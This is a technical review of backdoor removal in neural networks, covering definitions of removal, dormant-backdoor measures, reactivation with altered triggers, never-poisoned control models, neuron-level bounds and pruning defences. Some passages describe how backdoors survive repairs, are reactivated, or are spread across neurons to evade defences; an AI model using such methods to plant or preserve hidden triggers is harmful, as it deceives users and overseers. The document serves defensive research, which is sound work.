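Suppose a repair sets u to zero and leaves v at 5, and the rest of the network behaves exactly like a clean one. The neuron then outputs zero on every input, so neither the trigger nor any fainter or altered version of it adds anything to the score. The repaired network therefore meets the first three definitions wherever a clean network would.

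Then train it for one step on a triggered image labelled t. With learning rate η, and p the probability that the network gives to t, gradient descent changes the weights by

Δu = η(1 − p)v and Δv = η(1 − p)u.

If η(1 − p) is 0.1, u rises from 0 to 0.5 and the trigger adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the score. In a never-poisoned network with u = v = 0.1, the same step raises both weights to 0.11, and the trigger's contribution rises from 0.010 to 0.012. The contribution grows more than a thousand times as fast in the repaired network because the surviving weight v multiplies every change in u.

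TSBD can leave weights of this kind behind, because the weights leading out of a reset neuron belong to neurons in the next layer, which the method might not select. The effect occurs in real networks. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that repaired models with a low ASR quickly relearned the backdoor from a few triggered images, while clean models, and models repaired with the true trigger and correct labels, did not. So relearning removal is achievable, at least for a defender who has the trigger.

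### Measuring a dormant backdoor

Zhu and colleagues wanted to know how much of a backdoor remains inside a network once the original trigger has stopped working. Their backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), calculated in three steps, compares the backdoored model f, the repaired model g and a clean model c.

First, they use TAC to find the neurons in each layer of f that respond most to the trigger, and take the neurons with the same numbers in g and c. Second, they run triggered images through all three networks and compare the activations of the chosen neurons, using a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Roughly, CKA is high when two networks agree on which images resemble each other, and it equals 1 when their activations are identical. Third, they rescale the similarity in each layer, so that f scores 1 and c scores 0, and average over the N layers:

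BEC = (1/N) Σ_l [ S_l(g, f) − S_l(c, f) ] / [ S_l(f, f) − S_l(c, f) ]

S_l is the CKA similarity between two networks at layer l, so S_l(f, f) is 1. If the similarity to f at layer l is 0.9 for g and 0.4 for c, that layer contributes (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

Zhu and colleagues found that the BEC stayed high after defences that had brought the ASR close to zero. It was notably high for FST, and they attribute this to FST's reset of the last layer, which interrupts the backdoor's effect but leaves earlier layers able to respond to the trigger. Three defences had relatively low BECs: i-BAU, SAU (which trains the model against adversarial examples) and FT-SAM (which fine-tunes it towards flat regions of the loss).

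The coefficient is an imperfect measure of internal removal. The repaired network g is derived from the backdoored network f, so it keeps f's ordinary features along with any remaining backdoor, and some of the resemblance between g and f may come from those ordinary features. A clean network trained separately need not use neuron 17 for anything similar, so a better reference would be a network derived from f whose backdoor is known to be gone.

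CKA can also be unreliable. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, moving the representation of a single example can bring the CKA of two otherwise identical sets of representations almost to zero, without making the classes harder to separate. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the opposite error, in which standard CKA tends towards 1, even for unrelated data, when features far outnumber examples. If that happened in some layer, the BEC's numerator and denominator would both be close to zero, and their ratio would mean little.

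Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, looked for the residue in the weights instead. They compared the weight changes made by backdoored and clean fine-tuning of models that answer questions about images. Most of the main directions of change were similar, but one was nearly at right angles to anything in the clean model. Fine-pruning and the other existing defences they tried left at least 93% of the squared weight change along such directions. Deleting these directions reduced the ASR to zero, but keeping only them restored the attack only weakly. The backdoor therefore depended on ordinary weights as well as its own, which makes it hard to define an internal response that belongs to the backdoor alone.

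### Reactivation, and whether it finds the old backdoor

Zhu and colleagues' more direct evidence for dormant backdoors comes from altered triggers. They searched for one small change, shared by all images, that would make the original trigger work again on the repaired model. They did this both with access to the model's weights and with only its responses to queries. The table gives the average ASR of seven attacks on CIFAR-10, which was 98.26% before any defence.

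| Defence | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| i-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

When the attacker knew the weights, backdoors were hardest to reactivate after the three defences with the lowest BECs. For most attacks, BEC and reactivation rate were strongly correlated across defences.

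These results rule out neighbourhood removal for all six defences, but they don't establish that the old backdoor is responsible. An altered trigger may just be an adversarial example that happens to start from a triggered image. Zhu and colleagues reply by attacking clean models in the same way:

| Network and data | Clean, weights known | Repaired, weights known | Clean, queries only | Repaired, queries only |
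|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |

Repaired models are more vulnerable than models that never had a backdoor in every row. On Tiny ImageNet, the difference is about 31 points when the attacker knows the weights, which is hard to explain without some leftover backdoor or other damage specific to repaired models. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the difference is only nine points, or three when the attacker can only query the model. The striking figures in the defence table also come from CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, so most of the attack success they show would be possible against a network that never had a backdoor.

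Min, Qin and colleagues ran into the same difficulty, because the perturbations they first found also fooled clean models. They then penalised perturbations that misled a thoroughly repaired reference model. The remaining perturbations raised the attack success rate (ASR) on repaired models by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean ones. This is better evidence of a leftover backdoor, but the penalty favours perturbations that don't fool models resembling clean ones. The argument still needs a test showing that the same penalised search fails against a clean model when a second clean model is the reference.

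*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) similarly reports that models whose backdoors the attacker deliberately made weak are still substantially easier to steer towards the attacker's target than clean models. A low attack success rate (ASR) is therefore poor evidence that a network has no backdoor, even if reactivation experiments on CIFAR-10 exaggerate how much of a backdoor remains.

### What counts as a backdoor

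It is difficult to say what a defence should remove, because even models trained without poisoned data can have triggers that work like backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that such triggers are widespread in these models and that neuron pruning is largely ineffective against them.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged, so every poisoned image was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained model more likely to predict "cat". In another, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a small tennis ball to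 an image was enough to make the model predict "tennis ball". They also cite antlers in CIFAR-10, which make models more likely to predict "deer".

A white square in the corner of a photograph seems artificial because people know what photographs look like, but a defence has no formal description of that knowledge. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption, stated or not. Some defences assume that poisoned images form a separate cluster inside the network, and others assume that the trigger is small, which isn't true when the trigger is a hat.

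Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an image. Let G_φ(k) be the model's average performance on examples with that feature when exactly k other examples with it are in the training set. The strength of the feature is the benefit from one more example:

s_φ(k) = G_φ(k + 1) − G_φ(k)

If p training images carry the trigger, the assumption requires that, at a fixed fraction of p, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature with p examples by at least some margin δ. A second assumption is that a linear function of which examples are in the training set predicts the model's output with mean squared error at most ε. For a training set of n images and some constant C, they prove that if

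δ > 2pC ε^(1/2) n^(1/4)

then the solution of a certain optimisation problem is exactly the set of poisoned images. This is a demanding condition. With 750 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, the margin has to exceed roughly 22,000 times C√ε. The optimisation problem is also NP-hard in general, so the practical method uses a local search that the theorem doesn't cover.

Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each of eight attack settings and found that the trigger behaved like the strongest feature in seven. In the eighth, even half of the training data contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The trigger did stand out when they trained on random 30% subsets instead. Whether the assumption held depended on both the attack and how they measured strength.

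The theorem can't be applied directly to resets because a post-training defender has no poisoned training set to search. But the argument behind it still affects how one should define removal. If a clean network already outputs "tennis ball" whenever a tennis ball appears, a repaired network that does the same has not kept a planted backdoor. Comparing the repaired network with a never-poisoned one separates what the attacker added from what ordinary training would have produced anyway. Planted backdoors can also differ from natural weaknesses in who can exploit them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that anyone may be able to exploit a natural adversarial example, while the backdoors it constructs require a secret key.

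### The never-poisoned twin

A clean model is a fair control only if it has been through the same defence as the repaired model. Fine-tuning, pruning and resetting neurons change any network, so comparing a repaired model with an untouched clean one mixes the effects of the defence with those of the backdoor. The clean models in the reactivation comparison had not been through the defence, so part of the repaired models' extra vulnerability may come from the repair.

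Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, study this problem for clean accuracy. They train a twin with the same recipe, schedule and random seed as the backdoored model, run the same defence on both, and measure how much accuracy each loses. The benchmark software does not run without poisoned images, so most of the twins are trained on up to ten, and a twin is accepted only if its attack success rate is below 5%. They credit Abad and colleagues with recommending such a control earlier.

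If Q is clean accuracy, D the defence, p the poisoned model and c its twin, then

effect of poisoning on the cost = [ Q(p) − Q(D(p)) ] − [ Q(c) − Q(D(c)) ]

Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lowered the poisoned models' accuracy by 1.01 points and the twins' by 0.13, a difference of 0.88. SAU lowered the poisoned models' accuracy by 1.39 points and the twins' by 2.70, so its published accuracy loss can hardly be the result of removing a backdoor. The twins also started 2.06 points higher, so comparing only final accuracies gives a difference of 2.94 points for fine-tuning instead of 0.88. Xu and colleagues report both differences but identify neither as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, because that loss depends on why the poisoned models started lower.

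Clean accuracy sometimes rises after a defense for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. In BackdoorBench, training for three attacks, including WaNet and Input-aware, ends before the first scheduled reduction in the learning rate. The resulting networks are under-trained, so almost any further training improves them. TSBD's published results show a small average gain in clean accuracy, but the gain becomes a loss when WaNet and Input-aware are left out. Xu and colleagues also ran TSBD's released code on WaNet twins that had never been poisoned. It raised accuracy by 1.11 points for twins trained on the faulty schedule and lowered it by 2.59 points for those trained on the benchmark's usual one.

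Xu and colleagues revised their estimates after finding an error in their code. The program had drawn the attacker's poisoned images and the defender's clean images from the same random stream, so the two sets were identical. The defender was therefore fine-tuning on correctly labelled copies of the images whose labels the attacker had changed. After the sets were separated, the number of successful removals fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48. On CIFAR-10, the estimated effect of poisoning on the cost fell from 1.05 points to 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.34. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from −0.24 to 1.37. An error like this can make a defence look more reliable than it is, and readers could not detect it from a results table.

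Xu and colleagues conclude that whether a named defence removes a backdoor is "a property of the cell, not the method", where a cell is one combination of attack, model, training and defence settings. Fine-tuning with BackdoorBench's settings left an average attack success rate of 1.5% on the benchmark's own BadNets networks and 36.9% on theirs. When they gave the BadNets networks the faulty schedule, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the backdoor in 15 of 33 runs, down from all 33. Their version of NAD failed in all 14 runs at first, but succeeded in 13 of 14 after they rebuilt the second network it uses as a teacher.

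The twin also gives a baseline for the attack success rate (ASR). Xu and colleagues found that networks never exposed to the Blended trigger still assign 2–3% of triggered images to the target class. TSBD's final ASR of 2.61% for Blended is therefore about what we would expect from a network with no backdoor, although the two groups' setups differ and nobody has tested relearning on the TSBD-treated network.

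### Which definition a theorem should use

We can use test images to determine whether trigger removal holds for one known trigger, so a theorem is useful only if it covers a whole class T of triggers. If T contains the small variations of each of its triggers, trigger removal for all of T includes neighbourhood removal.

Since clean networks also fail against some small perturbations, a realistic theorem should compare worst cases:

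max over π in T of Pr( g(π(x)) = t ) ≤ max over π in T of Pr( c_D(π(x)) = t ) + η

where c_D is the never-poisoned twin after the same defence. Each side has its own maximum because a perturbation designed for one clean network may fail on another, so a comparison at the same π could condemn a perfectly clean model. This is the most useful target for reset methods when the repaired model will not be trained again. To prove it, one must bound how strongly the repaired network can respond to anything in T, including triggers that the attacker chooses after seeing the repair. A direct bound on the left-hand side would be enough, but only for a class T that clean networks also resist.

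Internal removal is easier to work with because the defender has all the weights and can calculate how a given change in the input spreads through the layers. It is more useful as a step in the proof than as the final claim, because the prediction stays the same if the response at some layer is small and the later layers cannot amplify it much. It is hard to find a bound that holds for every trigger in T and is still small after many layers.

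Relearning removal matters when users will fine-tune the repaired model on data they have not checked, and it is the hardest kind of removal to prove. One approach avoids analysing the fine-tuning. If the probability distributions of the repaired weights, with and without a backdoor in the supplied model, differ by at most δ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), then the expected ASR after any relearning procedure also differs by at most δ. Canonicalisation and certified unlearning, which bounds the difference from a model retrained without the unwanted data, are meant to provide guarantees of this type. TSBD leaves roughly nine-tenths of the weights in place before fine-tuning, and those weights can carry detailed information about the supplied model. Proving relearning removal for such a method would require analysing gradient descent from the retained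 weights, as in the toy example, but with millions of weights and many non-linear layers.

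## Bounds on what individual neurons contribute

A direct way to prove that a reset works would be to add up how much each remaining neuron can contribute to a trigger's effect, then show that the total is too small to change the prediction. The defender can compute this total from the weights, without analyzing training. But the proof is likely to succeed only if the backdoor depends mainly on a few neurons and the defender can find them.

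### Measuring a neuron's response

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced trigger-activated change (TAC). For neuron k and a set D of test images,

TAC_k(D) = (1/|D|) Σ_(x∈D) ‖ h_k(π(x)) − h_k(x) ‖₂

where h_k(x) is the neuron's output on image x and π(x) is the same image with the trigger. A convolutional filter outputs a grid of numbers, so the double bars stand for the length of the difference between two grids. If the trigger changes the grid in two places, by 3 and by 4, that image contributes 5 to the average.

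*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) defines TAC as the average of the signed difference instead of the average of its size. Under this definition, a neuron whose output rises by 1 on half the images and falls by 1 on the other half has a TAC of 0 instead of 1.

Under either definition, TAC measures a neuron's response to the trigger, not its effect on the prediction. A neuron can respond strongly and still be harmless if later layers give it no weight. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, a second 2022 paper by Zheng, Tang and colleagues, uses the effect instead. It defines a backdoor neuron as one that, when pruned alone, lowers the loss on triggered images with their correct labels by more than a threshold τ. The paper assumes that every backdoored network has at least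 one such neuron, and notes that all pruning defences depend on this assumption.

Resetting an influential neuron may not remove the backdoor, because the other neurons may be able to sustain the attack without it. Testing neurons one at a time can also miss those that can substitute for each other. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the target's score and the attack needs only 2. Removing either neuron leaves the attack success rate (ASR) unchanged, but removing both ends the attack.

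### A bound from the weights

To bound a neuron's effect, one has to combine its response with its outgoing weight. Take a network with one hidden layer, and let f(x) be the score of the target class minus the score of the correct class:

f(x) = Σ_j a_j relu(w_j·x + b_j)

Here relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, w_j and b_j are the incoming weights and bias of neuron j, and a_j is its outgoing weight. The network prefers the correct class when f(x) is negative, and the margin, −f(x), is how far the correct class leads.

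A trigger changes the input from x to x + δ. The output of relu never changes by more than its input does, so neuron j changes by at most |w_j·δ|. Adding up the neurons gives

| f(x + δ) − f(x) | ≤ Σ_j |a_j| |w_j·δ|

If the defender sets all the neurons in a set S to zero, their terms vanish. Writing f_S for the reset network,

| f_S(x + δ) − f_S(x) | ≤ Σ_(j∉S) |a_j| |w_j·δ|

If the right-hand side is smaller than the reset network's margin on x, the trigger cannot make the network classify that image as the target class. If the same calculation gives this result for every other class, the trigger cannot change the prediction at all.

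Suppose the margin is 2 and three neurons have terms of 5, 0.4 and 0.3. Before the reset the total is 5.7, so the bound does not rule out the attack. Resetting the first neuron leaves 0.7, which is less than 2, so the image is certified safe. Now suppose a hundred neurons have terms of 0.06 each. The total is 6, about the same as before, but resetting 15 of them still leaves 5.1. The defender would have to reset 67 neurons to bring the total below 2.

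These figures assume that the margin stays at 2, but a reset also removes anything the neurons contributed to ordinary recognition, so the defender must measure the margin again afterwards. If the first neuron in the small example had supplied 1.5 of the margin, only 0.5 would remain, which is less than the bound of 0.7, so there would be no certificate. In the large example, suppose each of the hundred neurons supplies 0.02 of the margin. After r resets, the bound is 0.06(100 − r) and the margin is 0.02(100 − r), so the bound is always three times the margin and no number of resets gives a certificate.

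For a known trigger, the same calculation gives the η of a removal guarantee, because the trigger can change the prediction only on images whose margin is at or below the bound. The defender can estimate the share of such images from clean images not used in the repair. With 2,500 clean images, there is a less than 5% probability that the true share exceeds the observed share by more than 2.5 percentage points. The defender can also calculate the bound after repair fine-tuning from the final weights, regardless of how training produced them.

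But the defender doesn't know δ, so they can't calculate the terms or see which neurons to put in S. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose neurons without knowing the trigger.

### Pruning neurons with large weights

Zheng and colleagues' first method, channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), uses a bound that holds for every trigger. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. For neuron k in layer l of a plain chain of layers, Zheng and colleagues show that this constant is at most

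‖w_k‖ · σ(W_(l−1)) · … · σ(W_1)

where w_k is the neuron's incoming weights and σ(W_i) is the spectral norm of layer i, the most by which its weight matrix can lengthen any vector. Multiplying by the length of δ limits the neuron's response to the trigger. It follows that a neuron with a small bound can't have a large TAC.

The defence relies on the converse, that neurons with large bounds respond to the trigger, but this doesn't follow. Zheng and colleagues support the converse with a scatter plot for one network backdoored by BadNets. The bound and TAC were strongly correlated in that network, and most neurons with extreme TAC also had abnormally large bounds.

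The product of the earlier norms is the same for every neuron in a layer, so CLP compares only the neurons' own weights. It prunes a neuron if the norm of its weights is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average, with u = 3 for CIFAR-10. CLP requires no images and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81% and clean accuracy from 94.03% to 93.36%. The best u depended on the architecture. It was about 9 for VGG-16, but that value did not work on the other networks tested.

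CLP's pruning rule cannot remove a backdoor that is spread across too many of a layer's neurons. In any list of numbers, at most a fraction 1/(1 + u²) can lie more than u standard deviations above the mean. For u = 3 this is 10%, so if a backdoor uses a fifth of a layer's neurons, CLP leaves at least half of those neurons in place. If a layer consisted of a hundred neurons with equal norms, none would be outliers and CLP would prune none of them.

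CLP also does not compute a strict bound. Finding a convolution's exact spectral norm requires a very large matrix, so Zheng and colleagues rearrange the filter's weights into a smaller matrix and use its norm as an approximation. Their test network, ResNet-18, also has shortcuts that carry signals around some layers, and these require extra terms in the bound.

### Why worst-case bounds are too large

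Even when each layer's norm is exact, the product of the norms can be far larger than a deep network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network has two layers with two neurons each, ignoring the non-linear functions. The first layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten alternating layers, the product is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1. The product is accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens in real networks.

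The bound is even larger if it has to cover every possible trigger. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a 3×3 colour patch changes 27 numbers by at most 1 each, so the length of δ is at most √27, or about 5.2. Multiplying this by 1,024 gives a bound of over 5,000, compared with a margin of perhaps 2.

A Blended trigger that makes up a fifth of each pixel looks faint, but it can change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.2 each, for a length of up to 11.1. A certificate that covers both triggers by limiting the length of δ must therefore also cover any repainting of a 6×6 patch, which has a length of at most 10.4. Such a patch could hide a small animal's head, and an ordinary clean network would fail this test.

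The defender could restrict T to 3×3 patches and, for a network with one hidden layer, calculate a separate bound at each of the 900 patch positions. These bounds are much tighter, but useful neurons still raise them, because some patch will contain exactly the edge that an edge detector responds to. A defender who resets neurons until the bounds are small enough will therefore also remove the network's ability to recognize ordinary images.

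### Perturbing the weights

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons whose weights are easy to disturb. Their method, ANP, multiplies the incoming weights of each neuron by 1 + p and its constant by 1 + q. It then searches for the values that raise the loss on clean images most:

max over p, q in [−ε, ε] of L( (1 + p) ⊙ w, (1 + q) ⊙ b )

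The lists p and q have one entry per neuron, and ε limits their size. Of three ResNet-18 networks, the two with backdoors made more errors under such disturbances than the clean one did. Most of their errors assigned the image to the attacker's target label, although no image contained the trigger.

Wu and Wang explain that a backdoor neuron barely activates on clean images and that suitable changes to its weights can activate it. This is plausible for a neuron close to its threshold, but ANP, like clean unlearning, can miss neurons that are far below it. With the default ε of 0.4, ANP multiplies a neuron's weights and constant by numbers between 0.6 and 1.4. If the weighted sum and the constant are both negative, they stay negative, so the search can activate the neuron only by changing earlier layers.

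To choose which neurons to prune, ANP gives each one a multiplier m between 0 and 1 and solves

min over m of α L( m ⊙ w, b ) + (1 − α) max over p, q of L( (m + p) ⊙ w, (1 + q) ⊙ b )

The first term preserves clean accuracy, and the second favours networks that withstand the disturbance. The defender prunes neurons whose multipliers end below 0.2, without fine-tuning. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP reduced the average attack success rate of six attacks from 97.59% to 1.15% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.47 percentage points.

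The paper has no theorem about removal, and one of its experiments makes a simple theorem unlikely. If sensitivity really identified backdoor neurons, a better solution to the inner maximisation should improve the defence. Wu and Wang varied the number of search steps against the Blended attack:

| Search steps | ASR with ε = 0.1 | ASR with ε = 0.4 | Neurons pruned with ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
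| 1 | 65.19% | 0.46% | 233 |
| 2 | 13.40% | 1.30% | 239 |
| 5 | 1.06% | 5.30% | 281 |
| 10 | 0.90% | 31.34% | 296 |

More search helped with the small limit but did harm with the large one, even though ANP pruned more neurons. Wu and Wang attribute this to large disturbances, which make many neurons sensitive, so the method can no longer distinguish the ones that belong to the backdoor. Clean networks also have sensitive neurons, though less sensitive than those in backdoored networks. The default setting therefore works partly because its search is weak, and a proof would have to account for that.

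Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, use the same kind of disturbance to detect backdoored models. They found that results varied greatly between searches and added a second step that separates ordinary features from suspect ones. They also found that an earlier detector could miss BadNets because the BadNets backdoor does not stand out among the features of the last hidden layer. A theorem that assumes the backdoor stands out may therefore not apply even to BadNets, one of the simplest attacks.

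### Looking for two peaks

In their second paper, Zheng's group examined each neuron's pre-activation, which is its value before the non-linear function is applied. For a convolutional filter, they used the largest value in its output grid. In most neurons of a backdoored network, clean and triggered images gave nearly the same distribution of values. In backdoor neurons, the two distributions had different centres, so the values from a mixture of clean and triggered images could have two peaks.

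Zheng and colleagues turn this observation into an assumption. If a fraction ρ of the training images carries the trigger, the pre-activation of every neuron follows

(1 − ρ) N(μ, σ²) + ρ N(μ̂, σ̂²)

where N(μ, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The means μ and μ̂ differ noticeably only in backdoor neurons. They state that the assumption comes from experiments and that their methods work only when it holds.

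They derive two results from this. The first concerns entropy, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance, so backdoor neurons should have lower entropy than the rest after rescaling to equal variance. This test requires the poisoned training images, which a post-training defender does not have.

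The second result relies on batch normalisation, a common component that records the mean and variance of each neuron's values during training. If the training set was poisoned, the recorded figures describe the mixture, and the defender can compare them with figures from clean images. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal:

D = log(σ_BN/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ_BN)² ) / (2σ_BN²) − 1/2

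where μ_BN and σ_BN are the recorded mean and standard deviation. As the differences in ordinary neurons shrink to zero, D does too, while in backdoor neurons it stays positive.

Suppose that clean values have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the trigger raises the mean by 5. With 10% poisoned images, the recorded mean is 0.5, the recorded variance is 3.25 and D is about 0.28. With 1% poisoned images, the recorded mean is 0.05, the recorded variance is 1.25 and D is about 0.012. Even when the assumption holds exactly, the signal is over twenty times weaker at the lower poisoning rate, and sampling error can hide it.

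The assumption also excludes some ordinary neurons. On CIFAR-10, a neuron that detects frogs has high values on a tenth of the clean images, so its values can have two peaks without any trigger. This could mislead the entropy test, but it matters less for the second test, because frogs affect the recorded figures and the clean sample alike. However, the second test relies on recorded figures that arrive with the model, and these are reliable only if the supplier has not changed them since training.

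In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, pruning by the second test left attack success rates between 0.64% and 7.03% for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and ten clean images were enough against three of the attacks. Both results concern the ranking of neurons, and neither bounds what a trigger can do after the highest-ranked neurons are pruned.

### How the rankings performed elsewhere

Iwahana and colleagues tested several neuron-based defences against six attacks on CIFAR-10. Average attack success rates after applying the defences were far higher than those reported in the papers that introduced them.

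| Defence | Which neurons it suspects | Average ASR, original paper | Average ASR, Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | Those with unusually large weights | 2.81% | 29.33% |
| ANP | Those sensitive to weight changes | 1.15% | 49.34% |
| RNP | Those that recovery after unlearning suppresses | 5.03% | 62.65% |
| TSBD | Those whose weights change most in unlearning | 2.18% | 47.38% |

Most of the individual results behind the averages are all-or-nothing. ANP left an ASR below 3% for three attacks and above 91% for the other three. After CLP, the WaNet network had a clean accuracy of 10.23% and an ASR of 100%, as it would if it gave every image the target label.

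The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older methods, because the attacks and triggers differ from those in the original tests (BadNets here uses a picture of a sunflower) and Iwahana and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method. They also replaced TSBD's penalised fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning, because the penalised version badly reduced accuracy in their tests. Even so, a theorem that applied to these defences under their usual settings would need assumptions that at least some of these networks violate. Iwahana and colleagues attribute the failures to poor agreement between the rankings and TAC, although neuron weight change (NWC) had matched TAC better than its rivals in tests by Lin's group.

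### Verifying that no trigger works

One can try to prove directly that no trigger in a class works, without looking for suspect neurons. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) does this for patches of a given size, pasted at the same position on every image. A patch's success rate is the share of images on which it produces the target label. The aim is to show that no patch reaches a success rate of θ, whatever its position and colours. This property is trigger removal for a whole class T, and its definition applies equally to a repaired network.

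The method draws K images at random and tries to prove that no single patch works on all of them. For each possible patch position, it uses abstract interpretation to track the range of values each neuron could take, however the patch is coloured. This gives conditions that a successful patch must meet, and a solver checks whether the conditions for all K images can be met at once. If there is no position where they can, the set is safe.

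A patch with success rate θ would work on all K images in a random set with probability θ^K, so at most a share 1 − θ^K of such sets could be safe. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is 41%. If clearly more than 41% of the sets are safe, the method concludes that no such patch exists. The network is usually easy to fool on a single image, so K = 1 tends to prove nothing, while very large sets take too long to analyse.

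Pham and Sun give the example of a network that recognizes handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of ten neurons. With error probabilities of 1%, they needed 95 sets to rule out a backdoor that targets the digit 0. This is the smallest number their statistical test allows, so the method must have proved all 95 safe. They needed 188 sets for the digit 2. They verified most of the clean digit networks they tried, but found patches with fairly high success rates for some supposedly clean ones.

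This is progress towards a removal guarantee, but on a very small scale. The example has 30 hidden neurons, whereas ResNet-18 has 4,810 by Wu and Wang's count. The method also excludes triggers that vary freely from image to image, which would be harder to verify because they include ordinary adversarial examples.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so there is no known algorithm that is efficient for all of them. Each ReLU is either on or off, and for any fixed on/off pattern the network is linear and easy to analyse. But 30 neurons have about a billion possible patterns, and 4,810 have more than 10^1,400. Abstract interpretation avoids listing the patterns by computing ranges for the neurons' values that are wider than necessary. In a deep network these ranges can grow as the products of norms do, until they are too wide to prove anything.

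### Neurons with two functions

Resetting neurons to remove a backdoor does little damage to ordinary recognition only if few neurons serve both. Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, tested for this overlap in a backdoored ResNet-18 by pruning one filter at a time and measuring two losses: the usual loss on clean images, and the loss on triggered images labelled with the target. Pruning some filters raised both losses, so those filters contributed to both tasks. Fully resetting such a filter to weaken the backdoor also damages recognition, however well the defender has ranked the neurons.

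They also note that the effect of pruning several filters together isn't simply the sum of their separate effects, which limits the use of single-neuron scores in a proof. The bound for one hidden layer can be summed over neurons only because it counts each neuron's largest possible effect. In a deeper network, resetting an early neuron changes the inputs to all later ones, so the defender has to recalculate their contributions.

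Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that common attacks create prominent backdoor neurons, but that an attacker can instead spread the backdoor through the network so that it resists neuron-based defences. The example of a hundred equal contributions is therefore realistic, and a theorem that assumes a few dominant neurons doesn't cover it.

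### Reconstructing the trigger's effect

Iwahana and colleagues' own method estimates TAC without the trigger, in the features φ(x) that the last hidden layer passes to the final one. For each class t, they look for the smallest single shift s that would move every clean image into that class:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (v_t − v_j)·(φ(x_i) + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean image i

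where v_j is the list of final-layer weights for class j. (The formula leaves out the final layer's constants.) For each class j, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so CIFAR-10 needs just nine constraints. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the global minimum.

They expect the shift to be unusually small for the attacker's target class, because poisoning moves that class's boundary closer to the clean images. On CIFAR-10, the target class's shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average across classes, while the smallest shift in a clean network was only 1.48 below. The defender then fine-tunes the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the shift.

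Iwahana and colleagues prove that if there are more features than constraints and no constraint direction is a combination of the others, a solution exists and can be found by solving an equivalent "dual" problem. Their evidence that this solution equals TAC is a close match in plots of trained networks, not a proof.

The match can't be complete, probably because the smallest shift is always a combination of the nine differences v_t − v_j, whereas the feature space has 512 dimensions. Any part of the real TAC at right angles to those differences is missing from the estimate. That part doesn't affect the prediction as long as the final layer stays the same, but it could if fine-tuning changes that layer.

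The method assumes that the attack has a single target class. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.71% to 2.43%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.73% to 92.24%. BadNets was the hardest attack to remove, with a remaining ASR of 10.88%. More clean data didn't help, as the ASR for BadNets was 3.53% with 1% of the training data and 14.18% with 10%.

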